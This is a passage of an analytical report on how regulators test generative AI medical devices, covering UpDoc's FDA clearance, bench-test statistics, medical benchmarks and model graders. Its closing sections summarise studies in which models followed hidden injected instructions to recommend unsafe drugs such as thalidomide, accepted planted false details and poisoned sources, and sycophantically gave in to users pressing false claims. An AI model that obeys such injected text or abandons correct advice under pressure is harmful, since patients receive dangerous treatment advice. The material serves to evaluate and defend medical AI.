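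Suppose a clinician sets a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for glucose before breakfast, with a 10% increase in insulin whenever the average of three readings is above that range. A patient on 40 units reports 150, 160 and 155. The average is 155, so the new dose is 44 units. Those three readings always produce the same dose, however the patient words them. A tester can check this rule across its whole range, as with any calculator, and the model cannot recommend a drug that does not exist.

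Further rules limit the damage from a bad calculation. No single adjustment can change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, concludes that the company got its model through FDA review by keeping it out of the decisions, and expects later companies to give their models a little more of the decision each time.

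UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, describes the same arrangement in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, in which the doctor authorises the adjustments in advance and the agent may not go beyond them. He adds that doctors still double-check the system in use. The cleared intended use covers insulin instructions, but the company's June press release describes a platform that also arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care teams. Innolitics was initially unsure whether the announcement concerned the same device, but McGuireWoods (2026) and Steptoe both connect it to the December clearance.

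### The Stanford trial

In its press release, UpDoc also mentions a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. The trial, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), included 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Half talked every day to an Amazon smart speaker, which asked about their glucose and insulin and gave them a dose from a protocol their clinician had chosen. The other half had usual care, plus a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

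After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using the speaker (81%) had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 receiving usual care (25%). The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the speaker, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached the right dose within the 56 days. The likely reason is that the speaker adjusted each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, and the clinicians 1.6 times. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

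The difference is large, but the trial was small and short, and it relied mostly on what patients reported. Glucose rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers did not compare the speaker with other insulin apps, so they could not tell whether the voice itself helped. Sixteen patients are far too few to establish safety. Even if 17% of users had a severe episode within eight weeks, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 did.

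More importantly for UpDoc, the trial did not test a language model. The speaker ran on Amazon's Alexa, and the researchers describe their system as "rules based and deterministic". Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the research system "wasn't UpDoc at that time", and Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the company began three months after the trial ended. The trial is reasonable evidence that frequent adjustments under a clinician's protocol help patients, and that patients will accept them from a machine. It provides no evidence on whether a language model correctly records what a patient tells it.

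### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

In September 2026, nine months after UpDoc's clearance, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. This seems to contradict the clearance if UpDoc uses a language model, as the company says.

The best explanation is the word "integral" in the FDA's definition. The agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) takes it to mean that the AI plays "a critical role in the device's primary functions" or directly enables its output. UpDoc's main output is a dose, which fixed rules compute. Patients can enter their data by keypad without talking to the app, so on this reading the language model is an optional way to enter data.

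This is an inference, since the FDA has not explained how it classified UpDoc. One could also argue that the model is integral, because one of the two cloud services exists to hold conversations and the company uses them to market the product. The company may instead have added the model after the clearance, but that seems less likely because Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc was already using several language models, including GPT-4.

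The definition will matter more once the FDA writes guidance for generative AI devices. If products like UpDoc fall outside the definition, a manufacturer could avoid the new expectations by using fixed rules for the final calculation. That would be fair with respect to the risk of an invented dose, but it would leave manufacturers of such products with no specific standard to meet for how accurately the model records what patients say.

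### A certified assistant in Europe

Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers doctors' medical questions, obtained a European certificate as a Class IIb device in 2025. Its manufacturer limits the model differently, by having it write answers from passages retrieved from a curated medical library and letting doctors open the sources. No fixed rule computes the answer, so the model can still misread a good source or leave out an important exception. The notified body therefore had to judge a product whose main output is generated text, a harder task than the FDA faced with UpDoc.

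The public can see very little of the evidence behind the European certificate. The notified body's assessment of the clinical evaluation is confidential, and manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. An outsider can learn what Prof. Valmed is for and its class, but can see the test cases, error rates and pass marks only if the manufacturer chooses to release them. Europe probably required more evidence than the United States did for UpDoc, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant cannot check how good that evidence was.

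### How mistakes can still reach the patient

Fixed rules give the right dose only if they receive the right values. Innolitics argues that the main danger with UpDoc's design is that the model will extract or pass on the wrong facts, rather than invent a dose. Suppose the same patient, on 40 units, now has readings of 124, 126 and 115. The average is about 122, so the dose should stay the same. If the software records "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 133 and the dose rises to 44 units.

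One such mistake would rarely hurt anyone, but it is more dangerous if it recurs, perhaps because the software handles a patient's accent poorly. UpDoc lets clinicians allow increases as often as every three days. Three increases of 20% in a row would raise the dose by 73% in about nine days, unless the maximum dose or a report of low glucose stopped them.

Omissions can be worse than misheard numbers. If a patient mentions that she ran out of insulin on Tuesday and the model fails to record it, the rules will treat her high glucose as a sign that her dose is too low, although she took none, and she will restart on a higher dose. The symptom lock has a similar weakness. The company says that UpDoc only logs whether symptoms are present and does not interpret them. But if a patient says she felt "a bit wobbly before lunch", somebody or something has to decide whether that counts as a symptom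 of low blood sugar.

The model could also misstate the dose to the patient, for instance by giving it as 40 units when the rules gave 14. The 20% limit cannot catch this error, because the software applies it before the model relays the dose. A manufacturer can largely prevent the problem by having ordinary software display the dose and any warning in fixed wording. Neither the FDA nor the company explains in the clearance documents whether UpDoc works this way.

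These mistakes are much easier to test for than bad medical advice, because each recorded value is either right or wrong. A manufacturer could have patients with different accents report known values and count the mismatches. About 3,000 independent values without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. UpDoc's PCCP already requires data imported from a new source, such as Apple's health app, to match manually entered values exactly. The FDA has published no accuracy figure for the speech and chat functions it cleared, which are more likely to go wrong than a data import.

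Later clearances could repeat this gap, because UpDoc can now serve as a predicate. Another company could cite it to argue that conversational data entry raises no different questions of safety, although nobody outside the FDA and UpDoc knows what UpDoc proved about it. A De Novo decision would have let the FDA set a minimum accuracy for recorded values in the special controls. The agency could still publish the accuracy each device achieved in future decision summaries, which would require little extra work from manufacturers that have already measured it.

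The design only works where clinicians can write down the rule in advance. Insulin adjustment suits it because professional societies publish step-by-step algorithms. There is no comparable rule for turning a chest X-ray into a written report. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA has given breakthrough designation to generative tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. The designation offers faster review but is not an authorisation. The output of these products is the generated text, so their manufacturers will have to prove that it is correct.

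## Bench testing before approval

When a device mainly generates text, such as draft X-ray reports, someone has to judge whether the text is right. Benchmarking, or testing the finished device on prepared cases, is the cheapest way to do this on a large scale. The FDA mostly uses the word for well-defined, published tests that several companies can reuse, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency would also consider tests a manufacturer develops for its own device.

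Engineers have long tested devices in a similar way. Lenz points out that benchmarking is essentially verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and that clinical confirmation is essentially validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. Bench tests are faster and safer than clinical studies, because a tester can present the device with several hundred simulated heart attacks and overdoses in an afternoon, and nobody gets hurt if it fails.

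### How to run a bench test

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that tells adults with new symptoms whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor within two days, book a routine appointment or look after themselves at home.

The company starts by freezing the whole device in the form it will sell, including the version of the foundation model and the settings that control randomness. A company that rents its model needs the developer to keep that version running, or the model could change during the test.

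The company then chooses cases that represent the intended use. It can draw up a grid of complaints, ages, existing illnesses and levels of urgency, and write cases for every cell. The wording matters as much as the medical content, because doctors tend to write tidy cases with "crushing chest pain radiating to the left arm", while a patient may type "chest feels weird, prob the curry". Real messages are the best source, but a new product has few. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is considering synthetic data and simulated patients, and asks how manufacturers should account for the differences between these and real cases. The engineers who tune the chatbot should never see the test cases.

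The company sets its acceptance criteria, the scores the device must reach, before anyone sees a result. It might require 95% confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies and that it sends no more than 15% of people with minor complaints to hospital. A company that chose its criteria afterwards could set them just below the device's score. Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should come from the design inputs (the written requirements that engineers build to), and that the FDA does not discuss how to write these for a device whose output varies. Her objection has merit, because nobody can test a requirement to "give safe advice" until someone has listed which advice is unsafe in which situation, and writing that list takes most of the effort for an open-ended tool.

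Testers run each case several times, because the same question can produce different answers. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh et al., 2025) provides a checklist of what studies of language model accuracy in healthcare should report, including how researchers handled this randomness. The company must also decide in advance how to combine the runs. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice in one run out of ten, the case could count as 90% safe or as a failure. For a missed heart attack, it is better to count the case as a failure, since each patient usually asks once.

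Graders then score the answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain or avoid. The FDA's suggestions, as Innolitics summarises them, include rubrics based on guidelines or validated by experts, and graders who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. At least two graders should score each answer without seeing each other's scores. Their raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two doctors each mark 5% of answers as unsafe at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of all answers, so an agreement of 92% would be hardly better than chance.

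Finally, the company reports the results for subgroups, such as older patients or people who write in broken English, because a good overall score can hide a bad score in one subgroup. If 30 of 300 cases concern patients over 80 and the chatbot handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate in that group could still be nearly 10%.

### How many cases and how many runs

If a device fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/n. So 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a claim of "under 0.1%" requires about 3,000.

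Each failure raises the number of cases needed to support "under 1%", to about 475 after one failure and about 630 after two. The company must set the size of the test beforehand, because a company that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad device.

A small test that allows no failures is also unfair to manufacturers of good devices. A device that fails on 0.2% of cases has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. If the company instead runs 1,000 cases and allows up to four failures, the same device passes about 95% of the time, and a pass still supports the claim that the failure rate is under 1%.

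The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population the claim is about. Three hundred versions of one heart attack story are not independent, and a set of cases that leaves out the situations in which the device is weakest does not represent that population. No test can cover every possible input, so how much a pass shows about the device depends largely on which cases were chosen.

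Running the same case repeatedly reveals faults that appear only some of the time. A fault that appears in 2% of runs has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, and a tester needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But repeats do little to reveal a situation that the device always gets wrong. If such a situation occurs in 1% of cases, a tester who runs 30 cases ten times each has a 74% chance of missing it, compared with 5% for a tester who runs 300 different cases once each. A sensible plan is to run many cases a few times each, and then run the most dangerous ones a hundred times or more.

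Rare emergencies should be sampled separately. If one user in 50 has an emergency, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about 60 emergencies, and even a perfect result on those 60 only supports a miss rate under 5%. The company should therefore deliberately collect at least 300 emergencies. It can then estimate how many users the tool's misses would affect. With a million users a year, 20,000 would have an emergency, and a miss rate of 1% would mean 200 people wrongly told to wait.

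### The FDA's ten test elements

The FDA groups its ideas for what to test into ten elements, which Innolitics lists with the agency's notes on each. Three concern safety, four concern clinical proficiency, and two concern generalizability, which means whether the device still performs well under different conditions. The tenth applies only to agentic devices. The table describes the elements in plain words, with an invented example for the triage chatbot.

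| Element | What testers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Speed in sending the patient to urgent care, with neither false reassurance nor needless alarm | Indigestion becomes pain in the jaw over five messages |
| Staying in scope | Resistance to pressure, hostile input and gradual drift, without refusing proper questions | A user begs for an antibiotic dose |
| Handling uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated facts, and referral to a clinician when needed | A guideline changed last year |
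| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and groups with special needs | A woman in late pregnancy asks about ibuprofen |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early | A user reports a headache but not how suddenly it began |
| Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | A user enters a temperature of 101 in Celsius |
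| Communication | Suitable reading level, empathy, no coercive language, no encouragement of blind trust | A user with little schooling must understand when to call an ambulance |
| Consistency | Stable answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations | Ten users describe the same chest pain differently |
| Subgroup performance | Similar quality across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels | A user calls fainting "falling out" |
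| Acting through other software | Plans that stay within limits, detection of tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps | The booking system fails, but the chatbot confirms the appointment |

Improving a tool on some of these elements can make it worse on others, which is a good reason to test them together. A chatbot that refuses every question stays within scope, but the FDA counts both that and sending everyone to hospital as failures.

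Graders can test whether a device's stated certainty is accurate if the device gives it as a number. When a chatbot rates 200 of its answers as 90% certain, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, it is overconfident, and users who rely on its stated certainty will be misled more often than they expect. Most chatbots express doubt in words instead, so the manufacturer would first have to find out how much certainty readers infer from words like "probably".

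Communication is harder to assess in a bench test than the other elements. A grader can measure an answer's reading level and mark coercive phrases, but cannot tell whether a frightened patient would understand it or a tired doctor would trust it too much. Regulators should therefore give a good communication score little weight until users have tried the device.

Manufacturers would choose the elements that suit their device's intended use and risk, and the FDA gives no pass marks. Averaging the elements into one score would be a mistake, because polite wording could then make up for missed emergencies. Separate pass marks avoid this but make the whole test harder to pass. A device with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Using more cases for each element is better than lowering the marks, because it makes a good device less likely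 to fail by chance.

### What South Korea asks for

South Korea's guideline of January 2025 is already in use. The ministry that issued it describes it as case studies and guidance on drafting applications (MFDS, 2025). The law firm Shin & Kim summarised its contents the following month.

The guideline first defines what counts as a generative AI device. It includes software that analyses a patient's records to write a personal treatment plan, and software that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease in a voice recording and writes a summary. It excludes tools that turn a doctor's dictated consultation into a note, and software that only searches or summarises records.

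Manufacturers must describe the scientific or clinical principle behind the model, the software versions, the operating environment and the type of cloud service. They must also state precautions, such as the need for a clinician to review the output. Evidence of analytical performance must show how well the software does its technical task, using measures suited to language models, and describe the manufacturer's protections against electronic intrusion. Evidence of clinical validity must show whether the output is medically sound, for which the guideline refers to scoring systems such as RADPEER.

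American radiologists developed RADPEER to check each other's work. A second radiologist reads the same scan and gives the original report a 1 for agreement, a 2 for an understandable miss, or a 3 for one that radiologists should usually avoid. The reviewer can also note whether the difference is likely to matter to the patient. Clinicians can score a machine's report on the same scale, which makes it easy to compare the machine with human radiologists.

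Such scoring is necessary because common measures of generated text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, are weak evidence of medical accuracy. They mainly count the words or phrases that the output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "There is no pneumothorax on the right side" and the output is "There is a pneumothorax on the right side", seven of the eight words match. A simple word count would score this at 88%, even though the output reports a collapsed lung that the patient does not have.

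The Korean and American approaches differ most in how they treat the foundation model. Shin & Kim reports that South Korea's ministry will oversee a medical foundation model only when it is part of the application, because a model that the application uses but does not contain may be upgraded regardless of the manufacturer's intentions. The FDA wants the manufacturer to test the whole device in either case. This protects patients better, since a patient gets the same advice wherever the model runs. But South Korea has gone further in practice. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays, as a Class 3 device. The ministry's reviewers had to judge the generated text itself, which the FDA's reviewers did not have to do for UpDoc.

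### What current medical benchmarks measure

Researchers have built public benchmarks that are much closer to clinical work than a licensing exam. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), from a team at OpenAI, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. The model under test writes the final reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 grading criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets.

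OpenAI's o3 led at release with 60%, while GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 raised this to 46% in August 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence about a device on sale today. The result on reliability is of more lasting interest. When o3 answered each conversation sixteen times and only the worst reply counted, its score fell by about a third.

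A percentage of rubric points is hard to turn into a safety claim. If a rubric for chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 20 for everything else, a reply that omits only the ambulance advice scores 67%, but the patient may die. HealthBench also supplies the previous turns of each conversation, so it cannot show whether a model would have asked the right question earlier. A 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks from clinicians' own work, such as consultations and documentation. These tasks are closer to what tools for doctors do, but the benchmark still has both limits.

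*First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures harm more directly. The researchers tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much each would help or harm the patient. The models' advice carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, typically of a necessary test or referral. The best models were still about 10 percentage points safer than the generalist doctors who answered the same cases.

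The finding on omissions is the most useful one for regulators. A grader who checks each sentence for mistakes will not notice what is missing, so rubrics need a list of necessary actions as well as a list of forbidden ones. The benchmark's main limit is its size, since a model with no severe errors in 100 cases could still have a true severe error rate of 3%. The cases also come from doctors who, unlike many patients, already knew which question to ask.

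In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a product that patients use. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions in 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they needed, and over-triaged about 65% of the cases that needed no medical visit, recommending more. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a relative played down the symptoms.

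These error rates are alarming for a product that millions of people can use, even though OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis. But they do not mean that ChatGPT Health fails half of its users who have an emergency. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, and 960 responses to 60 vignettes carry much less information than 960 different patients would.

The format of the test may have mattered too. *Evaluation Format, Not Model Capability, Drives Triage Failure* (2026) reports a partial repeat with 17 scenarios and five other language models. The original test required the product to choose one of four lettered options and did not let it ask questions. When the researchers let the models answer patient-style messages freely, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points overall, and from 48% to 80% for a case of worsening asthma. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words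 but chose a less urgent option from the lettered list. These results weaken the original finding but do not overturn it, because the repeat did not include ChatGPT Health and covered fewer scenarios. Manufacturers should test the device through the screen its users will see, with messages like theirs.

### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Developers train foundation models on text from the internet, so a model may have already seen a published benchmark's questions and answers. This problem is called contamination. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an experiment with HumanEval, a popular programming test. After researchers made subtle changes to the tasks, the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. A drop that large suggests that many models had learned the original tasks rather than how to program, although some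 of the new tasks may have been harder.

Manufacturers who rent a model can rarely rule out that it was trained on the test cases, but they can test it on newly written cases or on records created after its training ended. They can also change the names, numbers and wording of old cases and see whether the score falls. Hidden tests are a stronger remedy. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could carry out parts of the testing and hold datasets that manufacturers never see. The agency mentions its existing programmes for accrediting test laboratories and qualifying development tools as possible templates.

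A hidden test can leak, because each time a tester sends a case to a model on a developer's servers, the developer receives a copy of the question. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping it, and the third party can retire some of the cases each year. A company that takes the same test twenty times, changing its device a little after each score, will also gradually fit the device to the test, even if it never sees the questions. The third party should therefore limit attempts and report how many each company made.

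A test is saturated when most products score close to the maximum. Suppose two devices score 97% and 98% on a test of 500 questions. The difference is five questions, which could easily be chance, and some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. A saturated test is still useful as a minimum requirement, since a device that fails it has a serious problem. But passing it cannot show that a device is safe enough, because the test usually lacks rare and dangerous cases.

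Innolitics favours a common exam because it would let reviewers compare scores across applications. It would also help small manufacturers that cannot afford to build their own. But companies would tune their products to the exam, and no common exam will fit every intended use. Regulators could reasonably combine a shared hidden test for general safety with the manufacturer's own cases for the specific task.

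### Language models as graders

The large tests needed for statistical reasons produce many answers to grade. Running a thousand cases ten times each gives 10,000 answers. At three minutes per answer, two doctors who each graded all of them would need a total of 1,000 hours. According to the FDA's summary of its November 2024 advisory meeting, the agency's Dr Badano described three ways to evaluate generative AI: benchmarking, expert evaluation, and evaluation by another model. Experts are expensive and often disagree, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to use a model as the grader.

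The FDA has not ruled out using an LLM as the adjudicator. In a passage quoted by Innolitics, the agency says its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". HealthBench provides some support for the method, since GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that graded other OpenAI models, which would not meet the FDA's idea of independence. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that this is a practical concern, because language models tended to give their own text higher scores than people did.

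Innolitics, which sells testing services and has campaigned for model graders since 2024, suggests having people label 1,000 reports and training a model on those labels to grade the rest. In its proposal to the FDA, engineers and radiologists would audit the grader and expect to accept more than 95% of its verdicts. That threshold is too low when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are unsafe, and the grader catches 80 of them but also flags 198 safe ones. It would miss a fifth of the unsafe answers and still pass the audit, because it grades 97.8% of all answers correctly.

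Doctors who review only the 278 flagged answers will find 80 unsafe ones and put the failure rate at 0.8% instead of the true 1%. Checking a random 1,000 of the unflagged answers helps little, since only about two of them would be unsafe. A better check is to give the grader several hundred answers that doctors have already judged unsafe, including omissions, and count how many it misses, so that the manufacturer can correct its estimate. With that check in place, model graders are worth accepting for most of the grading, because they make it practical to test enough cases. Doctors should still grade every answer to the most dangerous cases.

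A model grader can also make the same errors as the device. If both models learned the same outdated drug dose, the grader will mark that dose as correct. Choosing a grader from a different developer only partly reduces this risk, since developers train on much of the same text. A rubric that states the correct dose reduces the risk further, because the grader only has to compare the answer with the rubric.

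### Expert panel or median clinician

A test also needs a passing standard. The FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The choice can decide whether a device passes. In the NOHARM study, the best models would have passed a comparison with generalist doctors, although experts judged some of the models' advice severely harmful.

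The argument for using the median clinician as the benchmark is that patients do not usually have access to an expert panel. If a device is safer than the doctor a patient would otherwise see, keeping it off the market until it matches a panel will lead to avoidable deaths. A panel also works under artificial conditions, with a complete written case and time to discuss it. When a question has several reasonable answers, the panel's consensus may depend on who happened to be chosen.

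A device that only matches the median clinician does worse than about half of clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also leaves open whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists, which could change the pass mark considerably. More importantly, a device's mistakes follow a different pattern from doctors' mistakes. Suppose doctors miss 10% of emergencies, scattered across many conditions, while a device misses 5%, all of them cases of diabetic ketoacidosis. Although the device misses fewer emergencies, it will give a patient with ketoacidosis the same wrong answer each time she asks. If a doctor misses it, she can see another, who will probably catch it.

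According to Wilson Sonsini, another option is to compare the device with the care people would get without it, such as a delayed specialist appointment or no care at all. This is the fairest comparison for a tool that serves people who cannot reach a doctor. It is also the easiest to abuse, because almost any advice can look better than none, and people who could see a doctor may use the tool instead. A manufacturer that wants this comparison should have to restrict the tool's intended use to people who would otherwise face such delays or go without care.

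Regulators can combine two standards. An expert panel can define the severe errors, such as sending home a patient with ketoacidosis, and the device would have to stay under a fixed limit for each type, however often doctors make the same mistake. For everything else, the device could be compared with practising clinicians who answer the same cases in the time they would normally have. Thirty doctors answering 50 cases each would produce 1,500 answers, enough to show how the median doctor performs and how widely doctors differ.

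## Fabricated and hostile inputs

A device can perform well on accurate input and still be unsafe when its input is wrong. Medical records contain misspelt drug names, results from the wrong patient, and diagnoses that one doctor guessed at and others copied. A language model also receives both its instructions and its data as text, so anyone who can add text to its input may be able to change what it does. A manufacturer therefore has to test its device on fabricated input, meaning input that contains something false, whether by mistake or on purpose.

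### Who could cause each problem

Bad input can reach a clinical device in five ways, and different people are responsible for each.

| Problem | Example | Who could cause it in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake in a record | A weight in pounds appears as kilograms | Any member of staff, a laboratory, dictation software |
| Planted falsehood | A record gains a false diagnosis that justifies a controlled drug | A patient, a dishonest employee, an intruder |
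| User pressing for a wrong answer | A patient insists that antibiotics cure flu | A patient, a relative, a doctor who is sure of a mistaken belief |
| Prompt injection | A referral letter contains hidden text meant to change the device's advice | Whoever sends the document, or a compromised software supplier |
| Poisoned data | Someone alters a guideline in the library the device searches, or plants false articles where model developers collect training text | Anyone who can edit the library or publish online |

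An honest mistake and a planted falsehood can give the device exactly the same text, so a manufacturer can test for both with the same cases. A hospital can estimate how often mistakes occur by auditing its records for errors such as wrong drug names, but nobody can predict how often people will attack a device that is not yet on sale. Attackers can also choose when to attack and can try again. If a device follows hidden instructions in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

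### Invented details in patient records

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how six language models respond to a single false detail. They created 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and physicians checked all the cases. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the invented detail.

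The models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the settings. A cautionary instruction lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and that of the best model, GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. Always choosing the most likely token did not significantly reduce failures, so they do not come mainly from randomness. However, a model that describes an invented syndrome in passing is counted the same as one that recommends treatment for it.

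*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs of the same test, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. One cautionary instruction lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, while GPT-4o's rate had fallen to 23% with its own. Two companies that license the same model could therefore sell devices whose failure rates differ eightfold because of a few sentences in their standing instructions, so a regulator can learn little from a published rate for the model alone.

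In February 2026 the same group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. This time the researchers told the models to look for false or fabricated medical information. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The material came from real hospital discharge notes in which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, 140 posts from public forums that repeated health myths, and simulated cases.

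With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of prompts overall and in almost half of those with discharge notes. They accepted the forum myths far less often. One note included a false recommendation that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Klang, one of the senior researchers, told Mount Sinai that the models can treat confident medical language as true by default. This default usually works because most sentences in most discharge notes are true. But a tool that summarises hospital records processes almost entirely confident medical language, so the falsehoods it encounters will be in the form that models are worst at catching.

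Other changes in wording also affected acceptance, which fell to about one in eight when the prompt suggested that many people believed the claim and rose when it appealed to authority. Models trained specifically for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, according to *Large language models and misinformation*, a *Lancet* commentary reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that a "medical" model is safer.

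### Users who press for a wrong answer

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. They asked five models for text that treated the two names as different drugs. A patient could easily do this by accident, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug.

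GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. Llama3-8B complied 47 times, and the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused only 21 of the requests. The researchers had already shown that these models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the result, and a test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly rejected 47 of the 50 requests.

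A newer study, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), found far lower rates on a different task. It tested five openly available models on 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible, doctor-checked false claim. Across 1.2 million trials, the models agreed with the false claim 4.65% of the time. The rate was 2.53% when the claim came with the question and 6.99% when the user objected after the model had answered correctly.

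Models also gave in more often to users who said they were physicians (9.01% of objections) than to laypeople (5.05%). This is a problem for manufacturers of tools for doctors, because these tools will probably defer most to their intended users. Supplying the verified answer in the standing instructions only reduced the share of objections to which models gave in from 7.8% to 6.3%.

The five models' rates ranged from 0.41% to 14.12% under objection. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, but the researchers also used it to judge every answer, including its own. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 480 trials, which makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule one out.

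The rates varied more from question to question than from model to model. This is the most useful result for a regulator, because two manufacturers with equally good devices could report very different rates if one chose easier questions. Longer conversations need testing as well. *MedPRESS* (2026) is a benchmark in which a simulated patient presses an unsafe health belief over five turns. It measures how often the model agrees with the unsafe belief, how often it keeps to the safe advice, and at which turn it changes its position. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a systematic gap between leading models' knowledge and the answers they maintain under pressure in clinical conversations.

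### Hidden instructions and poisoned sources

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They used 12 clinical scenarios, each with an unsafe treatment as the target, such as an opioid for a tension headache or, for nausea in pregnancy, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. In half of the conversations, the researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's message. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden instructions (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without them (3.7%). In 75 of the 108 with hidden instructions, the models still recommended it two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

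The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave it in four. These samples are very small, and even five unsafe recommendations in five attempts are compatible with a true rate of only 55%. Results from a single scenario are also weak evidence about any other.

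The attack also required someone to alter the patient's messages before they reached the model. A person with that much access could often alter the answer on the patient's screen too, and no choice of model would prevent that. For a hospital, the more worrying route is a document from outside, such as a referral letter, because the device has to read it to do its job. Attacks could also come from suppliers. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines how a company that builds the system around a model could manipulate it through hidden instructions or extra training. The experiments used 1,200 patient notes, and one aim was to make the model prescribe a particular drug more often, which a dishonest company might be paid to arrange.

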